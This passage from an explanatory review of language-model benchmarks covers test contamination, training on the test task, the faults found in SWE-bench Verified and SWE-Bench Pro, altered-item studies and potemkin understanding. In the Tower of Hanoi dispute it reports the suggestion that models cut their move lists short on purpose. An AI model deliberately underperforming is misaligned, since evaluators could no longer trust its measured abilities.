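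Other tests are kept secret. OpenAI has experts write the tasks for its GDPVal benchmark privately, and trained reviewers grade the results. Companies also report scores on internal tests. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, which reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing the test's contents or how the company had checked it. Secrecy protects against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the items or the scoring. A version of Shieber's problem with the cooked demo also returns, because the model's developer now asks the questions.

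Developers can instead search their training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a search can catch copied or paraphrased questions, but it is not designed to catch training on different questions of the same kind, which developers generally regard as legitimate.

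### Practising for the kind of question

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this practice training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it requires only knowing what the test is like. Developers can, for example, include many multiple-choice questions in the training data or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. The researchers don't consider it cheating, but they wanted to know how much of the difference between models it explains.

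They tested 56 base models, meaning models that had not yet gone through the further training that makes a chat assistant. They chose November 2023 as a dividing line because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. They then fitted each model's accuracy, A, with the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computation used in training, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The important number is θ, the lead of newer models over older ones with equal computation. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

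The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models improved little, while some older ones rose from chance level to respectable scores. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero.

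They also created such a lead deliberately. When they gave copies of the older models one round of the same practice, the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving both groups more practice removed the difference again.

Another experiment suggests that memorised items were not the cause. ARC tests school science, and HellaSwag tests everyday situations. Both are usually scored by checking which possible answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer and older models did equally well under this scoring, but newer models did better when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options.

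| Benchmark | Newer models' lead with lettered options | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Memorised answers would have helped with or without lettered options. But when the researchers scored MMLU without the options, the newer models' lead nearly vanished there too. Much of what looked like extra knowledge was therefore skill at choosing among lettered options. The older models' low scores had understated what they knew, since about 100,000 practice questions could hardly have taught them 57 subjects.

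The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Working through 600,000 mathematics examples might teach a model some mathematics as well as the format, so the models may not have been equally able before, even though their scores were equal afterwards. The equal scores do show that the older models could catch up with little extra training. The comparison also holds computation fixed, so newer models that used more of it could still be better. Some newer models were also much smaller than older ones that performed equally well, which makes them cheaper to run.

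Equal practice also changed comparisons between families of models. Before it, Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models had seemed to be guessing. Afterwards, the scores of all three improved, following much the same trend as computation increased. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their method to what happened with altitude training after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up.

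Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ran a larger study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training each model on the benchmark's own training set. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well each pair of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. The average rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before the training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

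This method ranks models by their potential after adaptation. That ranking is useful to a company that plans to train a model further, but a customer who will use the model as is needs the ordinary score. The method also requires access to a model's parameters, and the study included no model with more than 14 billion of them, so it provides little evidence about the frontier models of 2026.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

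Both kinds of inflation are hard to avoid when a benchmark uses public material. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from before the issue was resolved, and must edit the code to resolve it. The model passes an item only if its code passes all the hidden tests, which check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken.

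Some SWE-bench items were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 items, three engineers to each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software problems. AI developers soon reported scores on it with almost every major release.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the items were at fault, OpenAI selected 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these items (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

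Most of the faulty items had tests that rejected correct work. In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One item's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that could not be inferred from the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

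The audit covered only items that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 of the 500 items. A model that solved all the other items but none of these would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time. The slowdown may therefore have had more to do with the items than with the models.

OpenAI also found that models had been exposed to some of the items. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible to solve. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from the project's later release notes.

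OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per item. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled the text of a problem and its exact solution from little more than the item's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions.

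These examples prove that the models had seen some items, but OpenAI gives no count, so nobody can tell how much exposure raised the scores. Unfair tests lower a capable model's score, while exposure raises any model's score. Exposure also helps a model pass the unfair tests, because a model that remembers the original fix also remembers the details those tests require. Among models that could already solve the fair items, a higher score might mostly reflect better memory of the unfair ones.

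OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark on 23 February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test built the same way but with longer tasks. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's page *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer signs that they had already seen its tasks, and no model could recite a complete fix.

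The recommendation lasted five months. In July, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports, the company withdrew it after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Its automated review, which a researcher supervised, counted 200, and human engineers counted 249. The best score had meanwhile gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. For others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests wanted. (Whether a project's maintainers would accept a solution that passes is a further question.)

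*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) found similar problems in physics. Specialists checked the questions, stored answers and model responses in six benchmarks. Faulty grading, wrong stored answers or ambiguous questions accounted for most of the audited responses originally marked wrong. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction. The corrected score covers only the questions the specialists kept, so the two scores are not from quite the same test. Still, a correction of over 30 points is much larger than most of the differences companies announce between models.

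### Ranking models and certifying them

Benchmark scores can be off by ten points and still put models in the right order, so Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* separates two uses of benchmarks. A benchmark used as a compass shows developers whether one model is better than another. Used as a certificate, it would show that a model is good enough for some purpose, which requires the level of the score to be meaningful, not just the ranking. Koyejo thinks defenders of benchmarks usually have the compass in mind and critics the certificate, so the two sides are often arguing about different uses.

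The uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. A development team that follows a misleading ranking wastes its own time, but if a regulator approves a model because of a misleading score, the users suffer. A company can run a trial before it commits, while regulators often have to rely on evidence from developers, who have a reason to aim at whatever score the rules require.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote several of these studies, argues that benchmarks have worked because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even when scores do not. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks and agrees that statistical theory gave no reason to expect public, endlessly reused tests to work. He considers the rankings the main scientific product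 of benchmarks.

The evidence supports using benchmarks to rank models much better than it supports using them to certify a capacity, and the support for ranking is strongest for image models. Recht and colleagues found nearly the same order on new photographs, and network designs kept their order even on ImageNot. The support is more conditional for language models. A model whose score fell by 8 points from GSM8K to GSM1k could rank below one it had matched on GSM8K. Differences in preparation can also make one family of models look better than another when it isn't, and rankings from different benchmarks match much more closely once every model has had the same preparation.

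Hardt himself warns that the stability of older rankings does not extend to those that combine many different tasks. On popular benchmarks of this kind, adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones. Developers who want a guide to general ability therefore can't assume that a combined ranking will work as ImageNet's did.

None of these studies certifies a model for use. A fresh test can measure accuracy on one kind of item, as GSM1k did for grade-school problems, but even a careful copy of ImageNet gave a figure more than ten points away from the original. Koyejo notes that certificates exist for some medical devices and aircraft, where regulators know fairly precisely what the product is for. A general certificate for an AI system that people can use for almost anything would have to predict its behaviour in untested situations, and nobody yet knows how to make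 such a certificate.

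## Altered and lengthened test items

If a shortcut works on a certain kind of question, it will also work on new questions of that kind, so a new test written the same way as the old one won't expose it. Some researchers therefore alter items so that the proper method still gives the right answer but a remembered answer or a shallow rule gives a wrong one. For example, if someone changes 7 apples to 8 in a familiar addition problem, a model that recalls the old total instead of adding will get it wrong.

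Scores usually fall on altered items, for at least three possible reasons. The model may lack the capacity, it may have the capacity but use it unreliably, or the altered items may be harder for anyone, including people who clearly have the capacity. Repeated attempts help to distinguish the first two, because a model without the capacity should fail every time unless it can guess. To check the third, a tester can give the altered items to people or compare scores on items of matched difficulty.

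### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school math problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. One problem is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call when the first 10 minutes cost $0.60 each and later minutes cost $0.50 each. The filled-in templates made up 50 tests of 100 problems each, and every version of a problem takes the same steps to solve.

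Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, fell from 87% to an average of 79.1%, and its best and worst scores on the 50 tests were more than 12 points apart. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were reproducing solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

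The spread in scores is weak evidence for this. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that chance alone produces a wide spread. If a model has a 79.1% chance of solving each problem, its scores on tests of 100 problems will have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, which is more than the 3.0 points observed for Gemma2-9B.

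The size of the spread does reveal something about reliability. Suppose a model solves a random version of template t with probability qₜ. If its results on different templates are independent, the variance of its number of right answers is

Σ qₜ(1 − qₜ),

where the sum runs over the 100 templates. A model that always solved 79 templates and always failed the other 21 would score 79 every time, because every term would be zero. For a given average score, the variance is largest when the model has the same chance on every template. Gemma2-9B lies between these extremes, so it was apparently dependable on some templates and hit-and-miss on others.

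Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that anyone who truly understands a problem will also solve it with the names changed, so the scores should barely vary. They believe that people with scratch paper almost never get sums this easy wrong. That seems right, but they did not test any people.

The average fall is less certain than it first looked. Ivanova and colleagues found a significant difference for only four of the 25 models, and one of those had improved. Even four may be too many, because the published results seem to contain a copying error. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have exactly the same scores and standard deviations on the new versions as their instruction-trained variants, although their scores on the original problems differ by 17 and 13 points respectively.

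Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, using a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. They found significant changes in eight. The other 12 may also have been affected. With only 100 original problems, the sampling error for a model that gets 85% right is about 3.6 points, so a real fall of four or five points could easily be missed.

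The new versions also tend to have larger numbers. One original problem has 62 toys in total, while its template allows 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all three sums correctly to 82.1%, from 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. The model's accuracy on the whole benchmark fell from 88% to 82.1%. The estimate covers only one of a hundred templates, but Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers were larger across the dataset. When they adjusted for this, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant.

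They also varied the prompt to look for causes of the drop in performance. Phi-2's performance no longer dropped when it could write a program and leave the arithmetic to a computer. Gemma-2b's no longer dropped when the prompt made it list the given quantities first. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral were the only models for which they found no explanation except patterns learned from training data. The researchers acknowledge that these diagnoses are educated guesses based on the models' behaviour, but the diagnoses make a single explanation for all the models look unlikely.

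### Extra clauses

The Apple team also made the problems longer. In one version of the phone problem, the price drops again after 25 minutes. Another version has that drop and a 25% discount on bills over $10. These clauses add steps to the solution, and each step is another chance to make an arithmetic mistake.

Some test items add a clause that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

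| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One real clause added | Two real clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The small models' scores fell sharply with each added step that the solution required, while o1-preview's did not fall. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered every model's score, Phi-3-mini's by more than 65 points. Ivanova and colleagues, who doubted many of the other results, found this drop significant for all 25 models.

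But a clause meant to be irrelevant may seem relevant to a careful reader. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a reader might assume that the small kiwis should be subtracted. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 test of this idea. Apple had not released its irrelevant clauses, so the testers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, of which 945 were usable. When all 945 were included, scores fell much as they had in 2024.

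GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant. In one of the clauses it rejected, three of a basketball player's shots turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total. On the 117 remaining problems, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from no loss.

This version of GPT-4o was current when the Apple paper came out, so progress in AI can't explain why its score no longer fell. Ambiguous clauses are a better explanation. But GPT-5.5, which sorted the clauses, is itself a language model. If the same clauses confuse it and the models in the test, it would have removed exactly the ones that expose the weakness. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the falls in score were still indistinguishable from zero.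 But it is also a language model, so it could share the weakness.

Ambiguity also doesn't explain all of the 2024 failures. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with a clause that the solution ignored. These examples should have been enough to correct a reader who had only misunderstood the convention, but Llama-3-8B did no better with them and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Another problem listed the current prices of school supplies, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. o1-preview calculated the total using last year's prices.

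### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

A more drastic alteration keeps the task but changes one of its rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks, including addition in number systems other than base 10. In base 9, a 1 in the second column from the right stands for nine, so 14 + 27 is 42, because 4 + 7 makes one nine with two left over. Adding by columns and carrying still works, but sums remembered from base 10 give wrong answers.

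The researchers also asked an easier question under each changed rule, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the model had understood the rule. The table gives some of GPT-4's results when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Score with usual rule | Score with changed rule | Score on easier check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
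| Working out a program's result | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Drawing an object with code | Upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |

GPT-4 usually understood the changed rule but could not apply it reliably. The other three models, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and PaLM-2, also mostly did worse under changed rules.

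Base 9 might be harder than base 10 for anyone, for instance because sums tend to have more digits, and Wu and colleagues accept that they could not fully match the difficulty. Their base 8 results offer a fairer comparison, because by the same reasoning base 8 should be no easier than base 9, but it is more common in text. GPT-4 scored higher in base 8, which familiarity explains much better than difficulty does. When told to think step by step, it scored 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9. Without that instruction, the gap widened to 82.3% against 23.4%.

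On the compass task, PaLM-2 scored 91% with directions turned by 180 degrees and 84% with the usual ones. Reversed directions are therefore not hard for every model, and GPT-4's score of 9% must come from something particular to GPT-4. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two models had different training data.

GPT-4 did have some general method of addition. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%, still below the 99.9% it scored in base 10 with the same help. Sixteen examples are far too few to contain the answers to the other sums, so GPT-4 either had most of the method already or could pick it up very quickly. Its score without examples therefore understated its competence. Across most tasks, models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the changed ones, so Wu and colleagues think reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

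### Invented languages

Critics of language models sometimes call them "stochastic parrots". The strong form of this charge is that they can only recombine surface patterns of text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested this with invented languages whose correct sentences look very unlike ordinary text. They gave the models a description of each language's rules but no examples. They ran each task 50 times on each of GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen. Qwen was tested both with and without reasoning before its answer.

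In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When they told it to write a story in a language built from those pairs, a median of 57% of the letter pairs in the output came from the list. When they gave it the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English, the figure was 0.2%. Both prompts included the list, so seeing the pairs can't account for the difference.

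The translation tasks were much harder. One used ordinary letters and combined about 15 rules of vocabulary, tense and word order. Another had about 17 rules and used mainly numbers and punctuation marks, so the right answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen with reasoning occasionally matched the answer keys exactly. On the second task, its median similarity to the right answer was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o did fairly well on the task with letters but scored 0.06 on the second, and OLMo and Llama scored zero.

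A model would not get 15 rules right at once by luck, so even a few exact translations are strong evidence against the parrot theory, though much weaker evidence of a dependable capacity. Two extra rules also seem too small a change to explain GPT-4o's fall, which suggests that it relied on familiar symbols to apply the rules. Similarly, most models did worse on the story task, which had only one main rule, than on tasks with two or three rules that kept ordinary English words. The researchers call this comparison exploratory because they scored the tasks in different ways.

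### Longer puzzles

Someone who can add by columns can add longer numbers by the same method. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models can extend a method in this way, using four puzzles that can be made any size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

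The team, also from Apple, mainly tested reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size. Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop a general ability to solve such problems.

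One of the puzzles, River Crossing, had no solution at the larger sizes. In it, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. The reply credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The models scored zero on these impossible puzzles, as any solver would have. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition that N pairs can cross in a boat with k places only if k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1.

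Lawsen also blamed output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and 13 disks would take 82,000, which is over the allowance. But most models failed before reaching nine disks, when the list would have fitted easily. Lawsen conceded this and suggested that models cut their lists short on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", but one such remark doesn't show how often this happened.

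Occasional slips could also produce a collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it solves n disks with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets 99.6% of moves right would solve 7 disks 60% of the time, 8 disks 36%, 9 disks 13% and 10 disks less than 2%. On a graph this looks like the sudden loss of an ability, even though the model's accuracy on each move hasn't changed.

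Shojaee and colleagues report that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help, which fits the idea that the models' trouble was in carrying out the steps. But mistakes in carrying out the steps don't alone explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, or why they could make over 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but struggled with puzzles that have shorter solutions. Lawsen responds to the last point by arguing that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while another of the puzzles, rearranging stacks of blocks in the fewest possible moves, requires a search through many options.

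A better test would measure the error rate per move. If the rate stays the same as the tower grows, slips are enough to explain the collapse. If it jumps at a certain size, the model's method doesn't extend that far. The original experiment used a simulator that checks every move, so the data needed to calculate these rates should exist.

Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, so that they didn't have to write out thousands of moves themselves. The models nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that they could state the method, but not that they had worked it out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and they could have remembered the program.

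The models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier, so the problem sizes at which they failed don't indicate what models can do at the end of 2026.

### Choosing between the explanations

All of the main studies repeated their tests in some form, but they differ in how well they controlled for difficulty.

| Study | Repetition | Control for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | 50 versions of each problem | Similar number ranges, though the numbers came out larger |
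| Długosz and colleagues | The same 50 versions | Statistical adjustment for larger numbers |
| *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* | 10 versions of each problem | Language models removed ambiguous clauses |
| Wu and colleagues | Many items per task, such as 1,000 sums | Easier check questions and several number bases |
| Zimmerman and colleagues | 50 runs per task | None across tasks, though one control ruled out copying from the prompt |
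| Shojaee and colleagues | 25 samples per size | None, since difficulty was what they varied |

In most cases, the repeated results suggest that the capacity is unreliable rather than missing. A two-digit sum in base 9 has more than a hundred possible answers, so GPT-4 could not have got 38.6% of them right by guessing. There is stronger evidence of a missing capacity where success fell to zero, as it did for OLMo and Llama on the translation without letters. Even then, the model may have failed at only one of many necessary steps.

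None of these studies compared models with people on the same altered items. Shojaee and colleagues come closest with an observation about AIME. Models did worse on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, while human contestants did better. Greater difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the models' lower scores, and the researchers suspect that the 2024 problems had leaked into training data. The comparison is rough because different people enter each year, but it shows how useful a human baseline can be for interpreting a drop in model scores.

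People can also check whether an altered item has a clear answer. Luo and colleagues had two reviewers label 96 of their edited logic puzzles without seeing the expected answers, and the two agreed on every one. Nobody has published a similar check of the kiwi problem and similar problems, though it would be easy to find out how many people subtract the five small kiwis.

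## One concept tested in several ways

Altering a test item usually changes its details but not the kind of question. A tester can also keep the concept and change what the model has to do with it. Someone who understands what a haiku is can define it, recognise one and write one about the weather. Teachers rarely check all three, because in people these skills tend to go together. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argued that these skills often don't go together in language models.

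One of their examples concerns the ABAB rhyme scheme. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line in a poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". The word had to rhyme with "out", but GPT-4o chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said that it doesn't. They call such failures *potemkins*, after the Potemkin villages, which were elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

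### Keystone questions

Mancoridis and colleagues define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). They use this definition to say when a short exam can show that someone understands the concept. For the haiku, the relevant texts include poems and possible definitions. Only one interpretation, f\*, is correct. A person who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, has a wrong interpretation and will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The researchers argue that human misunderstandings are generally few and regular, which is why an examiner doesn't need to ask about every poem.

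A *keystone set* S is a smallest set of questions such that, for every interpretation f that a human might have,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

No human with a wrong interpretation of the concept is right about everything in the keystone set S. A model has potemkin understanding if it is right about everything in S but its interpretation is wrong outside S. The keystone set is a valid test for models if models and humans have the same possible interpretations.

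That condition is stronger than necessary. It would be enough for every wrong interpretation a model might hold to cause at least one mistake on S. But to know this, an examiner would have to know how models go wrong, and school exam writers have only had to know how students do. The argument has the same form as Luo and colleagues' identification theorem, with human misunderstandings as the list of candidates.

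The framework doesn't allow for occasional mistakes, because a function always gives the same answer to the same question. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, and a poet who understands haikus may still miscount a syllable. If every error after a correct definition counts as a misunderstanding, then a poet who defines a haiku correctly and miscounts a syllable also has potemkin understanding.

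### Defining and using 32 concepts

In their main experiment, the researchers asked models to define a concept and then tested whether they could use it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Of the 224 definitions the models gave, 94.2% were correct. The table gives the results on the three other tasks for concepts that the model had defined correctly.

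| Task | What the model had to do | Answers collected | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Decide whether an example fits the concept | 2,030 | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generating | Write an example that meets extra conditions | 224 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 791 | 0.40 | 40% |

The last two columns differ for classifying because a model that guesses at yes-or-no questions gets half of them right. The researchers doubled the error rate for this task so that 1 would mean no better than chance. They didn't double the other two, so a reader who wants ordinary error rates should halve the first figure only. (The version of Mancoridis and colleagues' paper in the conference proceedings prints 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

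Results varied widely by subject. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of the psychological ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors when it wrote or edited examples of biases. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to construct a game, though they had only one attempt per concept. The overall rate for editing mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 answers.

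A definition may be too weak a keystone. The researchers accept that a teacher might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the student understands it. They therefore simulated stricter keystones, which required up to four correct classifications as well as the definition, and counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more classifications right. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four added classifications. The researchers call this gain modest, although the share roughly doubled. Ten correct classifications in a row is also a demanding standard, since a person who is right 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time.

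### What the missing human baseline leaves open

Mancoridis and colleagues write that no human would give the combination of answers GPT-4o gave about the rhyme. They didn't test any humans. They inspected the failures, judged that people who understand the concepts would not make such mistakes, and printed a selection. Their judgment is reasonable for the rhyme, but people do recite definitions they can't use, and plenty of students pass exams that way. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* makes the related point that academic exams favour people who are good at exams and don't always reflect students' true abilities.

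Some of the tasks also require much more than understanding the concept. In game theory, a model might have to produce a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a set number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). An economics student could define the term and still get this wrong at the first attempt. Some literary prompts combined a technique with a theme, a compulsory word and a condition such as using no adjectives. A model that wrote a good paradox with an adjective in it would have failed even if it understood paradox.

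The material on biases is the most doubtful. It came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the right answer. In one post, a young man worries about why his girlfriend guards her phone. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to see selfish motives behind what other people do. Competent judges could easily disagree about that, and all but one of the models had their highest classification error rates on the biases.

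These objections weaken the comparison with people more than the finding about models. Automatic checks graded the game theory edits, so vague labels can't explain why models got between 31% and 51% of them wrong. A correct definition from one of these models was therefore poor evidence that it could use the concept. The experiment didn't test students, so it can't show whether the models' misunderstandings are different in kind from students', as the word "potemkin" suggests, or just more frequent.

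### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might fail to use a concept because it has a wrong but consistent idea of it, like the person with the 5-8-5 haiku. To test this, the researchers had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they gave each item back to the model that had written it and asked whether it fitted the concept. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in under 2%. The paper doubles these rates and reports them as 0.22, 0.64 and 0.03, because here too a model answering at random would contradict itself half the time.

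The second procedure needs no human graders and works with any subject. It starts with MMLU questions that a model has answered correctly. The model writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them, and then grades its own answers in a new query. It also adds a subtle error to each answer and grades the altered version, because otherwise a model that marked every answer correct would appear perfectly consistent.

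In one case, a model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote its own question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they would be third cousins. When it graded this answer, it marked it wrong.

About 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones, and the paper again doubles this figure, to 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and both count as misunderstanding. If it accepts a wrong answer, the procedure misses the error. This is a good argument that the model has made at least one mistake, but the mistake need not be about the concept. The planted errors are meant to be hard to see, and someone who understands the subject well may still overlook one through carelessness.

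The two measures rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most often about their own examples, yet had two of the three lowest failure rates on the MMLU procedure. DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent about its examples than DeepSeek-V3 but did worse on the MMLU procedure. If both measured how well a model grasps concepts, their rankings should agree more closely.

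### Similar gaps in newer studies

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on the frontier models of 2026, but several studies have found related gaps. One of the largest is in *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what other people know and believe. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, a Llama model recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required it to apply that knowledge. The gap varied with the model and the task. Adding help to the prompt closed part of it, as did further training.

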